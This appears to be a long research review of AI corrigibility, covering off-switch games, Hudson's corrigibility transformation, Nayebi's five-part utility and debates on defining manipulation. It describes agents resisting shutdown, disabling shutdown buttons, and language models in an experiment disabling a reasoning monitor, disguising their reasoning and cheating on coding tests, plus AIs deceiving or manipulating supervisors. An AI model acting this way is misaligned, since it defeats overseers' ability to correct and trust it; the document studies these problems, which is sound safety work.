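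A robot that learns from its supervisor will move down the table. Once it has learned everything it expects to learn from her, it has no further reason to defer, which Arbital calls the problem of fully updated deference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of the plan's worth, like Benavoli and colleagues' robot, has no reason to wait for a supervisor who makes mistakes.

Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that an agent with a settled goal will treat people's power to overrule it as a drawback, even if the goal is human welfare. Suppose ten people in a million can switch the agent off. If the agent adds up everyone's welfare with equal weight, ruining those ten lives lowers the total by only one part in 100,000. Clark's argument doesn't apply to an agent that expects people to catch its errors. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly note that a robot that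 knows its supervisor's values perfectly may still lack some fact that she has.

### A sign error

People most need an off switch when a robot has stopped asking what they want because it wrongly believes it knows. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey describes a robot that can follow a safe plan worth 1 or a risky plan that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. In one robot in ten, a sign error in the reward function makes the risky plan appear to be worth either 2 or 54.

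The faulty robot is still uncertain, but it considers the risky plan better than shutdown in both cases, so an order to shut down can't change its decision. The fault coincides with the bad case 5% of the time, which produces an average loss of 2.5. Nobody can gain more than 2 in this game, so the supervisor can't get a positive average payoff whatever she orders.

If the designers hard-code obedience to shutdown orders, she can order the safe plan, which a working robot carries out, and stop a faulty robot as it heads for the risky plan. The average is then 0.9. But if a route avoids the place where the shutdown button works, the faulty robot takes it.

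Carey concludes that designers should look for shutdown behaviour that depends on one small, verified module instead of on the whole prior and reward function. This seems right, because the off-switch theorem shows that a rational agent can prefer to be supervised, but it gives no protection if the beliefs behind that preference are wrong.

### Ferns and cacti

Private information can cause problems even if neither the human nor the AI makes mistakes. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of the off-switch game in which each sees only part of the situation. According to Nayebi's summary, giving the human more information can make the AI less willing to wait, because the AI's decision to ask is itself informative.

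A small example shows how. A robot has a tray of plants and can see whether they are ferns or cacti. Its supervisor can't see the plants, but she knows whether tomorrow will be wet or sunny. All four combinations are equally likely. The robot can't describe the plants, only ask whether to put them outside. These are the values of doing so:

| | Wet | Sunny |
|---|---|---|
| Ferns | 3 | −1 |
| Cacti | −5 | 7 |

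If the robot always asks, the supervisor has to average over the two kinds of plant. She refuses in wet weather and agrees in sunny weather, for an average of (7 − 1)/4 = 1.5. If the robot instead puts ferns out without asking and asks only about cacti, she knows that every question is about a cactus. She still refuses when it's wet and agrees when it's sunny, but the average rises to (3 − 1 + 7)/4 = 2.25, which is the best they can do.

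Suppose she has no forecast. Putting out either kind of plant is worth 1 on average, so she always agrees and the robot loses nothing by always asking. With the forecast, she is a better judge, but the robot bypasses her half the time. If it could tell her which plants it had, it could always ask, and the average would be 2.5. The failure comes from poor communication, but a capable AI will often know things that it can't easily explain to its supervisor.

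### Rewarding an agent as if it had refused

All of this assumes an AI that is already trying to serve people. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) instead constructs a corrigible version of nearly any goal, good or bad.

Hudson's definition concerns updates to the agent's goal, including shutdown, that people send through designated channels. A goal is corrigible if disabling these updates, so that they always left the goal in place, would never change which actions are best for the agent. An ordinary paperclip maximiser fails this test because it will go out of its way to block updates, which it would have no reason to do if they didn't work.

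The construction has four steps:

1. Add a choice to every action, so that the agent also decides whether to accept or refuse any update that arrives. Refusing must cost nothing.
2. For each action, predict how well the original goal would do in the long run if the agent took that action and refused updates.
3. Reward the agent with this prediction as soon as it chooses the action, whether or not it refuses. Add a small bonus, δ, if it accepts.
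4. Set the agent's discount factor to 0, so that it cares only about the reward for its current choice.

In symbols, the new reward for taking action *a* in state *s* is

*R*_C = *Q*_G(*s*, *a*, refuse) + δ if the agent accepts updates,

and the same without δ if it refuses. *Q*_G is the long-run value under the original goal.

Hudson illustrates this with a robot that has to reach a target. The direct route crosses a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button off the route disables such requests. Suppose the direct route is worth 8 if the robot never stops, and the detour to the button reduces that to 7. If requests come half the time, taking the direct route and accepting them is worth 4 on average. Let δ be 1.

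| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse shutdown | 8 | 8 |
| Go straight, accept shutdown | 4 | 9 |
| Press the button first, refuse | 7 | 7 |
| Press the button first, accept | 7 | 8 |

With its original goal, the robot goes straight and refuses to shut down. If the designers only removed the option to refuse, it would press the button, because 7 is more than 4. The construction therefore first lets the robot refuse without penalty, so that pressing the button only wastes time. The transformation then copies the value of refusing into the row for accepting and adds the bonus. The robot now goes straight and accepts. If a request comes, it loses nothing it cares about, because it has already received its 9.

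The robot still plans ahead, since the prediction of 8 accounts for the whole route. But it doesn't care about its own future, which removes the usual reason to protect its goal. Hudson therefore gives up the long horizon that most of the incoherence arguments assume. The transformation also drops state-based utility, because the reward depends on the choice itself and not on the state it leads to.

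### What Hudson's theorems guarantee

The theorems cover "basic" goals, which place no value on the agent having one goal or another.

- The transformed version of every basic goal is corrigible.
- Until the first update request, the transformed agent does as well by the original goal as the original agent would. This assumes that the world responds to what an agent does and not to what goal it has.
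- No other corrigible goal leads to better results for the original goal, if updates are guaranteed to leave the agent's goal in place.
- The transformed goal is also "interruptible", meaning that the agent has no reason to avoid actions that people might stop halfway.

Hudson also proves a converse that partly supports Yudkowsky. If the agent has a rich enough choice of actions, a goal can be interruptible only if its reward ignores the actual results of each action. Hudson meets this condition by rewarding choices according to their predicted results.

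An agent can meet this definition and still refuse every correction. For example, a short-sighted agent might get a reward of 1 for refusing an update and no other reward. Its best action is the same whether or not updates work, so its goal counts as corrigible. Hudson's construction does better because it includes a bonus for accepting updates, but the definition doesn't require one.

The construction also works only if the robot loses nothing by refusing to shut down. If people would fight a robot that refused, going straight and refusing might be worth 5 instead of 8. The transformed robot would then press the button, because it would get 8 for that and 6 for going straight. Hudson notes that the agent has no strict reason to avoid blocking updates unless it loses something by doing so, and recommends building update channels so that disrupting them leaves the agent at least slightly worse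 off. The agent will also deceive its supervisor if that helps with the task, as Holtman's agent would.

Another drawback is that the agent plans as though nobody will ever stop it. Suppose its supervisor has said she will switch it off at noon. At five to twelve it may start a two-hour repair and leave the machine in pieces, because the repair would have been worthwhile if it had refused to stop. Given the earlier impossibility proof about couriers and bets, we should expect something like this from an agent that ignores its own shutdown.

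### Hudson's experiments

In the first gridworld, an agent crosses two tiles that each send a shutdown signal 90% of the time, but only one is a designated channel. The agent should disable the other tile, leave the designated one alone and accept its signal. Hudson trained agents in five ways, with 64 runs each.

With both tiles active, the transformed agents accepted the designated shutdown in 89% of runs, about as often as the signal came. No other kind of agent accepted it in more than 10% of runs. In 62% of their runs, agents that couldn't refuse shutdown pressed the button that disables the designated tile. When that tile was already off, every transformed agent reached the target.

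One of the comparisons is less informative. Some agents could earn 128 for accepting shutdown and only 32 for reaching the target, yet they rarely accepted. Hudson had first trained all the agents on examples of refusing shutdown, and these agents seem never to have discovered the larger reward. The transformed agents received their bonus every time they chose to accept, which is much easier to learn from.

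In the second gridworld, an agent collects ripe and unripe fruit. Picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggers an update that makes the agent pick only ripe fruit. When fruit was plentiful, transformed agents accepted 98% of updates and standard agents accepted 5%. Agents that couldn't refuse updates avoided the supervised fruit almost entirely, and also picked a third less of the ripe fruit.

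Hudson then gave 64 coding problems to three language models. The models could pass the tests only by cheating, and the prompt told them to cheat. Another model monitored their reasoning and would block the code if it detected cheating. When the models had the option to disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time on average. With a prompt based on the transformation, the rate fell to 1%. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%, while the models cheated as often as before.

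This is weak evidence for the transformation, because the new prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor but "without actually disabling the monitor". A plain instruction to leave the monitor alone might have worked just as well, but Hudson doesn't report testing one. Training a model on the transformed reward would be a better test. It would also show whether the model comes to care only about its current choice, which Hudson considers a reasonable default but can't prove.

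### Nayebi's five parts

Nayebi builds deference into the utility function itself. The setting is the off-switch game with private information, and the AI can also send messages. Its utility is a weighted sum of five parts:

1. Deference: +1 for proposing an action and waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the probability that the off switch works.
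3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything it says is true, −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: a penalty based on attainable utility preservation.
5. The task, with a value between −*B* and *B*.

The low-impact part replaces the original penalty's best attainable values with scores for features of the world, averaged over the agent's beliefs. Suppose the features are "the switch works" and "the power is on". The agent expects scores of 0.9 and 1 if it does nothing, and 0.5 and 1 if it acts. The penalty is the average difference, (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2.

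The weights must be far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a failure of deference, honesty or low impact. If *B* is 1 and the low-impact penalty is either 0 or 1, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 are enough. Here are the possible totals, before any penalty for affecting the switch:

| What the AI does | Lowest total | Highest total |
|---|---|---|
| Waits, tells the truth, low impact | 10 | 12 |
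| Waits, tells the truth, high impact | 7 | 9 |
| Waits, lies, low impact | 2 | 4 |
| Acts without approval, tells the truth, low impact | −4 | −2 |

The ranges don't overlap, so even the most valuable task can't outweigh a higher row. Nayebi proves in general that every optimal policy waits, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth, keeps its impact to a minimum and only then pursues the task. This holds however the information is divided and however unreliable the human is. If the human is also vigilant and shutdown does no harm on average, the AI doesn't leave people worse off.

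This AI is still an ordinary maximiser, because a weighted sum of separate parts is a single number, though Nayebi describes the separate parts as a way to avoid the limits of a single reward. The AI avoids the earlier contradictions because its utility depends on whether it asked, what it said and what would have happened if it had done nothing, none of which is a feature of the final state alone.

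The single-round theorem is sound but not very surprising, since the AI defers because deferring scores highest. The AI also has to ask permission for everything it does. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' car example, a car designed this way would show its off switch even to a toddler.

Truthfulness doesn't rule out manipulation either. Silence counts as truthful, and the AI picks whichever permitted message best serves its task. For example, a robot asking for approval to vacuum at night can mention that this will save twenty minutes and leave out that it will wake the neighbours. Nayebi relies on the low-impact part to block misleading statements that lead to irreversible outcomes, but it wouldn't block this omission, because waking the neighbours isn't irreversible.

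### Errors and longer tasks

A real AI would have to learn the five parts from data. Nayebi proves that the probability of failure in a single round is at most

*C* × (planning error + 4 × error in the learned utility),

where *C* gets smaller as the gaps between the weights grow. For the weights above, *C* is 7/3. If each part is off by up to 0.01, the weighted total can be off by 0.2, and the bound is about 1.9. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no information. Changing the weights doesn't help much, because larger weights also magnify the errors. With errors of 0.01 in each part, no choice of weights brings the bound below one half.

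Longer tasks cause a deeper problem, because an AI that earns points for deferring and telling the truth in every round has a reason to stay switched on. With the weights above, and leaving the task aside, an honest round earns 11 points and a lie loses 8. Suppose a round after shutdown earns nothing, and a lie now would secure one more honest round. An AI that values the next round at 0.9 of the present one would then lie, because it would gain 9.9 points and lose 8.

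Nayebi's multi-round theorem excludes this by requiring the gaps between the weights to outweigh everything that could happen later. According to the extended version of Nayebi's paper, when the low-impact penalty is all or nothing, weights alone can meet this requirement if each round counts for less than a third as much as the one before. For more patient agents, Nayebi suggests capping rewards.

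The discount factor γ must in fact be below 1/9, not just below 1/3. The condition requires the low-impact weight to be greater than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of all the weights. The other three safety weights are each larger than the low-impact weight, so the sum is more than four times that weight, which gives the bound of 1/9. Such an agent gives little weight to anything beyond its next step. Nayebi, like Hudson, therefore gives up the long horizon, though Hudson's agent at least regains its foresight through predictions.

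The bound on failure also grows quickly with the number of rounds. With a discount factor of 1/3, a ten-round task multiplies the effect of any error by nearly 30,000.

### Checking an agent after somebody has changed it

These guarantees no longer hold if an attacker rewrites the AI's utility function. Nayebi proves that no program can take an arbitrary agent and environment and always decide correctly whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. No program can do this in every case. One can build an agent that runs any given program and misbehaves only if the program stops, so a program that could always predict whether such an agent will misbehave would solve the halting problem.

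This limit applies to almost any interesting question about arbitrary programs, and designers can avoid it by building agents that are easier to analyse. Nayebi instead proposes checking behaviour over a fixed number of steps, and states that a randomised test can do this efficiently without revealing the AI's weights. But Nayebi wants to check that a violation has zero probability, and random trials are poor evidence of that. An agent that misbehaves only when given one particular 20-digit code would almost certainly pass a million random trials.

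### Who would repair the off switch?

Soares and colleagues' four original criteria ask for more than obedience. Here is how the designs compare:

| Criterion | Uncertain agent | Hudson's agent | Nayebi's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts changes or shutdown | Shutdown, if it trusts the human's judgement enough | Both, through designated channels | Shutdown |
| Doesn't manipulate or deceive | Not guaranteed | Avoids blocking updates only when that is costly | Doesn't lie, but can mislead |
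| Repairs safety measures | Yes, if the repair is cheap enough | Has no reason to | Loses points for it |
| Builds only corrigible agents | Not part of the model | Yes, if designers can list the actions that create other kinds | Yes, by assumption |

Carey and Everitt prove that an agent that learns people's values is shutdown aligned under certain conditions, but none of these conditions forbids manipulation. Hudson's extension for new agents penalises every action on the designers' list by more than the agent could gain from it. Nayebi stipulates that each new agent inherits the same five parts.

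The designs differ most clearly in how they treat repairing a broken off switch. The uncertain robot in the first example expects 6 with a working switch and 2 without one, so it would give up as much as 4 to fix a broken one. Hudson's agent values each action as if it were going to refuse updates, so a working switch adds nothing to an action's value. Nayebi's design penalises any change to switch access, including improvements, so an AI that repairs a broken switch can lose up to 5 points.

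## Does the informal idea have a crisp definition at all?

None of these designs meets all four of the 2015 criteria, and they fail different ones. Perhaps nobody has found the right definition yet. It is also possible that the criteria do not describe a single concept, or that one of them, non-manipulation, has no precise definition.

### An agent that doubts its own formula

Yudkowsky thinks a simple idea may underlie the criteria. In Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*, he describes an agent that sees itself as its programmers see it, as unfinished and liable to contain mistakes it can't detect. When its calculations favour some drastic action, it doubts the calculations and asks before acting.

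Ordinary uncertainty about a goal doesn't produce this behaviour. Suppose the coffee robot is certain that people want coffee, and unsure only whether they want it strong or weak. When its supervisor reaches for the off button, the robot can only conclude that she wants a different strength. A capable enough robot could also ignore such hints, dissect her brain to learn her preference, and continue making coffee. Yudkowsky wants an agent that allows for the possibility that its whole method of learning from people is wrong, without treating this as one more probability to average over, but nobody has expressed that idea mathematically.

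A reader suggested an agent that thinks nearly every outcome is worth minus a billion and only a small target is worth anything. It would take very small steps, but it would be cautious only in the ways its list of possible goals required, so the coffee robot's problem would remain.

Yudkowsky suspects that the idea doesn't depend on human values, because aliens would want the same disposition in an AI they built, and so would an AI building another AI. The definition could then be short even though human values are complicated. If nobody can formalise it, he would find relying on a trained version unnerving, because people can learn little from testing a weak AI about how the same principle will work in a much smarter one. He would also want specific safeguards, such as a suspend button, with the general disposition as a backup.

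### Does everything follow from one concept?

Harms still believes that corrigibility is a single, simple concept, even though his formula for it rewarded ruining the world. Informally, he wants an AI that works to keep its "principal", the person it answers to, free to fix the AI's flaws. He illustrates this with dozens of short stories about an AI called Cora and her principal, Prince. Cora learns English so that Prince can correct her by speaking. She removes a rusty nail from a wall because it could make him too sick to correct her. She draws cats when he tells her to, because giving orders is one of the ways he corrects her.

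The concept also excludes some good behaviour, which a list of virtues wouldn't do. For example, Cora discovers a cheap treatment for stomach ulcers and doesn't mention it, because she was looking for ways to make money and doesn't care about sick people.

A reader objected that the stories show why each behaviour is useful, but not that the behaviours are parts of one concept. They would start with a working shutdown button and add requirements as gaps appeared. Harms compared that to building an animal one organ at a time, where the failure of incomplete animals to live is no evidence about whether a complete one would.

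This is a good reply to people who infer too much from failed partial designs, but it doesn't show that there is a single coherent concept behind them. One of Harms's own stories suggests otherwise. Prince gets drunk on Friday nights, which leaves him less able to correct Cora, and she could secretly drug him to change the habit. Harms admits that this would directly empower Prince. Cora decides against it because such acts often have nasty consequences and might shift power from him to her. So the rule against manipulation doesn't follow from empowerment alone. Harms's more careful definition says the principal must be able to fix flaws "freely", but he explains freedom partly as the absence of manipulation, the term that needed defining.

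Harms and the reader also disagreed about whether corrigibility is a goal or a restriction on other goals. The reader could imagine a corrigible paperclip maker and a corrigible diamond maker. Harms asked what each would do with a spare hour. If both spent it writing about their own possible flaws, they would be the same agent, and corrigibility would have replaced their goals. If they made paperclips and diamonds, they would be less corrigible than they could have been. The reader chose the second answer, but would still call those agents corrigible and treat self-criticism as a separate virtue. Most of the formal work fits the reader's view, since Holtman and Hudson both start with another goal and modify it.

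### Cutting the concept down

Hudson wants to narrow corrigibility to a single requirement, that the AI not resist changes to its goal, and defines a corrigible goal just as narrowly.

Hudson argues that only one of the five desiderata of Soares and colleagues should be kept, the one against preventing the button press. Obeying the button follows from it once a shutdown channel exists, and pursuing an ordinary goal until the button is pressed isn't part of corrigibility. The ban on causing a press goes too far, since people sometimes want an AI to ask them to switch it off. Subagents don't need a separate requirement, because building an unstoppable helper is one kind of irreversible damage, and designers need to prevent every kind.

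Hudson calls a property anti-natural if a ranking of end states can't straightforwardly express it. Non-resistance is anti-natural, but according to Hudson the other properties aren't, because designers can write them into the goal as a preference for end states that resemble the starting point or allow an easy return to it.

Harms pointed out that the criterion against manipulation had disappeared. Hudson answered that manipulating the programmers has drastic and permanent effects, so it counts as irreversible damage too. Harms then asked how anyone could tell, from the physical state of the universe in 100 years, whether somebody had manipulated him in 2032. Hudson replied that an end state could include the history that led to it, although nobody knows how to specify every type of manipulation.

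This concession undermines the division. Once the ranking can depend on histories, it can also encode "never disabled a correction", as TurnTrout's history-based function did by assigning 0 to any history that contained "disable". So either non-resistance and non-manipulation are both anti-natural in Hudson's sense, or neither is. The narrow definition is precise enough to prove theorems about only because it leaves out the hardest part.

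### The valet and the photo albums

Turner suspects manipulation has no crisp definition. His informal definition of corrigibility requires an AI to allow modification and not to manipulate anyone, but the measure in *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* covers only the first requirement.

Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, gives an example of why manipulation is so hard to define. An ageing billionaire is dividing his money among his grandnephews, and asks his valet for the family photo albums to help him decide. The billionaire won't get through them all, so the valet can influence the will by choosing which photos go on top. Even if the valet tries to be fair by making a representative selection, he has to decide what it should represent. The billionaire says he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it after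 some gentle coaxing. Or the billionaire may be going senile and want to decide as he would have in his prime, which he misremembers.

Armstrong's argument has three steps:

1. An AI could learn to avoid a list of bad methods, such as threats, tricks and slanted information. But if it can convince anyone of anything in a pleasant hour's conversation, no list is complete.
2. We therefore have to judge the outcome, by comparing what the person ends up wanting with some ideal version of what they should want.
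3. That comparison requires the person's true values, or at least a range of acceptable ones. An AI that knew those could pursue them directly, so corrigibility would add little.

The argument is convincing for an AI that can persuade people of almost anything. For weaker systems, an incomplete list may cover most of what they can do, and we can recognise a threat without knowing what the victim truly values. Armstrong also thinks moderate corrigibility is useful as an intermediate step. If designers remove an AI's motive to push someone in a particular direction, its influence becomes more like a random walk. A thousand one-unit pushes in random directions typically move a person about 32 units, compared with a thousand units if every push is in the same direction.

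Even deceit is harder to define than it looks. Suppose a woman always assumes that her brother will arrive ten minutes later than he says. If he expects to arrive at 9:00 but tells her 8:50, his false statement gives her a more accurate belief than the truth would have.

### What is the AI trying to do?

In the comments on *The limits of corrigibility*, Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah argued that corrigibility depends on what the AI is trying to do, rather than on its methods or their outcomes. Shah's example is an AI that encourages the billionaire to judge charities by their administrative costs. The AI is corrigible if it does so because it has noticed that he is frugal, but not if it gives the same advice because that would make charities easier for it to evaluate.

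Christiano suggests asking the AI what it is trying to achieve in a conversation. If it says it wants the user to believe X, the user can object, and a corrigible AI will change its behaviour. If it gives a misleading answer, further questions will probably expose an inconsistency unless it invents an elaborate set of lies. Christiano hopes this gives a sharp distinction between corrigible and incorrigible AIs, because there is little middle ground between answering honestly and keeping up such an elaborate deception.

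Armstrong replied that true answers can mislead too. An AI steering the billionaire could say that it was helping him write his will to the best of his abilities, as its programming specified.

Carey and Everitt defined their version by behaviour because behaviour is easier to test. A definition based on intent handles some cases better. If a bot lies to keep a user talking and she sees through it, the bot can pass their test but not Christiano's. An agent that makes its helper corrigible, and so happens to reassure its programmers, hasn't tried to manipulate them. But Shah acknowledges that nobody has a good definition of an AI's motivation or a good way to check for bad motivations. Researchers now have to define "trying" instead of "manipulate". This may still be progress, because they can examine the inside of an AI but have no similar access to people's true values.

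### A truthful philosophy lesson

Suppose Ana plans to leave her savings to an opera house. She asks an AI to teach her moral philosophy, and everything it tells her is true. After ten lessons she wants to leave the money to an animal charity instead. Did the AI manipulate her?

The example supports Turner's suspicion. In his blue shoes case, the warning sign was that buyers ended up with the same colour whatever they had first wanted. It would also look suspicious if all the AI's pupils ended up favouring animals. But everyone who studies arithmetic also ends up agreeing, so we can't tell from the pupils' agreement whether a clever propagandist or a sound argument persuaded them.

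On Armstrong's view, the answer depends on Ana's true values. The lessons helped her if she had always cared most about suffering but had never thought it through; otherwise, they led her astray. But she may have wanted lessons because her values were unsettled. In that case, there may be no fact about her true values for the AI to discover, which would make Armstrong's requirement impossible to meet rather than just difficult.

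Wei Dai, another commenter, put nearly the same case to Christiano. In it, an honest AI offers to explain the arguments for and against some value. Its understanding of philosophy is slightly biased, so it gives certain types of argument too much weight, and its efforts to be clear make those arguments very convincing. Ana could question it for hours without finding anything wrong, because it is hiding nothing.

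Christiano accepted that Ana might reach the wrong conclusion. He wants an AI that tries to help people in the way they want help, and he doesn't expect it to eliminate moral error. The AI should defer to Ana as she is now, even if the lessons have changed her. Wei Dai worried that small errors could then build up, because the values of the person who is supposed to correct the AI would shift along with the AI's. Christiano thought it plausible that changes in work, schooling, family and religion over the last few centuries had changed people's values more than AI will, also without their endorsement.

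Christiano's verdict that the AI is corrigible seems reasonable, but it means a corrigible AI can lead people by honest steps to a position they would now reject.

### Recent attempts to separate teaching from steering

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Byrnes guesses that neither manipulation nor corrigibility has an exact definition that would be useful for alignment. He thinks people imagine a self whose choices have no earlier causes. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it, we attribute the press to Bob's will instead of Ahmed's. But all desires have causes, so the better someone understands Ahmed, the less sense it makes to ask which choices are really his. He also says people tend to call influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't.

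He considers an AI that has no preference about what Ana ends up wanting. He rejects this proposal because a good teacher notices confusion and tries to clear it up, which requires caring what the pupil ends up believing. A reader suggested that the AI could aim for Ana to understand the arguments fully, without aiming for any particular conclusion. This works well for a single argument, but it doesn't determine which arguments the AI should present. If there are ten sound arguments and time for three, the AI can choose among 120 different sets, all of them truthful.

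Harms proposed distinguishing facts that change someone's plans from influences that change what they ultimately care about. Under this proposal, an AI may tell Ana that a shop is closed, but it shouldn't tell her intense stories about the suffering of pigs that make her care more about pigs. The distinction is fairly clear, but it rules out the lessons that Ana asked for.

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, would ask whether Ana trusts the process that changes her mind. He builds on the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle. If Ana trusts a course of study and learns that it will leave her 70% confident that animals matter more than opera, she should be 70% confident already. The same reasoning doesn't apply to getting drunk, because she wouldn't trust her drunken judgment. Many people also refuse heroin although they know they would enjoy it and want more. Demski calls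 a change legitimate when it respects the principle. Ana's lessons meet this test, but she would also trust Wei Dai's biased teacher in advance, so that teacher's lessons could meet it too. Demski expects legitimacy to be as complex as human value, which brings back much of Armstrong's conclusion.

Another commenter outlined a rule under which the AI may act only if the person's possible future selves would, on the whole, approve, including those from futures in which the AI did something else. Suppose the AI has ten options, one of which is to show Ana an irresistible advertisement for paperclips. The future Ana who sees the advertisement loves it. The other nine learn from an honest AI that the advertisement would have led to a world filled with paperclips, and they are horrified, so the AI doesn't show it. If the same nine heard an honest description of the philosophy lessons, they might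 well approve.

The rule depends on how the votes are weighted. If the AI's options included a thousand versions of the advertisement, the converts would outnumber everyone else. The commenter acknowledged this kind of difficulty and expected the rule to fail for extremely intelligent systems if it relied only on future humans.

### The definitions side by side

This table compares the main definitions and designs against the four original criteria. "Values" means what the designers or the AI must know about what people want.

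| Definition or design | Accepts correction | Avoids manipulation and deceit | Repairs safety measures | Creates only corrigible agents | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner's strict corrigibility | Yes, for a given correction | No | No | No | Not needed |
| Soares and colleagues' payment | Shutdown | Only over the button | No | No | Not needed |
| Holtman's payment and penalty | Shutdown or a new reward | Only over the button, if tampering is costly | Partly | Partly | Not needed |
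| Thornley's POST and neutrality | Shutdown, if resisting is costly | Removes one motive | No | No | Not needed |
| tailcalled's stop button | Shutdown | Only over the button | Has some reason to | No | Not needed |
| Turner's non-obstruction | Not required | Yes, if people end up worse off | Not required | Not required | How people would pursue each goal in a set |
| Carey and Everitt's shutdown instructability | Shutdown | Partly, over shutdown | Yes | Its subagents must stop too | When stopping is better |
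| Attainable utility preservation | Shutdown that is about to happen | No | No | No | Not needed |
| Turner's policy-modification measure | Counts any change, even a reversed one | No | Indirectly | No | Not needed |
| Harms's formula | Intended, but the formula fails | Penalises every change of values | Indirectly | No | Roughly |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' uncertain robot | Shutdown, if it trusts the person | No | If cheap enough | No | Learns them |
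| Hudson's transformation | Updates and shutdown | Only over updates, if blocking is costly | No | If designers list the exceptions | Not needed |
| Nayebi's five parts | Shutdown | Forbids lies, but not misleading truths | Loses points for it | By assumption | Not needed for deference |

No entry in the manipulation column is an unqualified yes. Non-obstruction, shutdown instructability and Harms's formula cover the most beyond the shutdown button, and all three require some knowledge of people's values, as Armstrong would predict. Nayebi's rule against lying doesn't require that knowledge, but it wouldn't stop Ana's AI from manipulating people, because that AI never lies.

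Non-obstruction does not cover whether an AI accepts correction. Turner's policy-modification measure omits whether the AI does what people asked. Few definitions give an AI a reason to repair a broken safeguard, and few can limit which agents it creates without relying on a designer's list or an assumption.

### If there is no crisp definition

The lack of a definition isn't by itself evidence that corrigibility is anti-natural. Competent planners can make good coffee even though nobody has defined it exactly. Vagueness also makes it harder to prove that corrigibility conflicts with coherent planning, because an impossibility theorem needs a precisely defined property. One of Harms's readers took "anti-natural" to mean that corrigibility's simplest mathematical description is fairly complicated. The lack of a definition would support that claim, but it is different from the claim that corrigibility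 fits badly with coherent planning.

Byrnes argues that if manipulation is part of a mistaken picture of free will, an AI will have less and less use for the concept as it understands people better. It may want not to manipulate anyone, yet gradually shift social norms towards paperclips and regard this as helpful advice. Greater capability would then weaken corrigibility, which is close to what Yudkowsky fears.

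But some manipulation can be described without assuming an uncaused will. In one reader's example, an agent tells another something false, and the second believes it and acts in a way that serves the first agent's preferences. Understanding the victim better makes this deceit easier to recognise. Byrnes's argument is stronger for cases like Ana's, where nobody says anything false.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued that an exact concept probably does exist. A general intelligence solves problems by dividing them into smaller ones. If the part working on one subproblem could take over the parts working on others, the intelligence would never finish anything complicated. Any powerful intelligence must therefore have some way for its parts to work together without manipulating each other, and Wentworth guesses that there is one natural way to do this.

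Byrnes doubted that minds have such separate parts. In his example, someone drying a sweater to go out keeps the evening in mind, and so doesn't shrink the sweater in a hot dryer. Wentworth answered that people do get caught up in subgoals and forget what they were for. Even if he is right about minds, the comparison may not extend to people and AIs, because a subgoal serves a larger goal that is already settled, whereas Ana is still working out what she wants.

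Another commenter suggested telling an AI not to do anything its user would consider manipulation, and to report borderline cases so that she can decide. That seems workable, even though the concept is vague, if the AI mainly wants to follow instructions. An AI that also wants something else has a reason to look for forms of influence that she wouldn't recognise, including ones that stop her from asking the right question. Suppose she would wrongly approve one manipulative plan in a million. An adviser who came up with one such plan a day would rarely get one past her, but an AI that searched through a billion would find about a thousand that she would approve, and could choose the most effective.

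Harms had hoped that a rough version of corrigibility would be enough to start with, because an almost corrigible AI would help people find and fix its remaining flaws. In 2025 he became less confident of this, because two minds may behave almost identically yet be built very differently. Turning a nearly corrigible AI into a fully corrigible one might therefore mean building an almost entirely new mind. He also expects the visible signs of trouble to disappear while the AI still has flaws that would matter once people rely on it.
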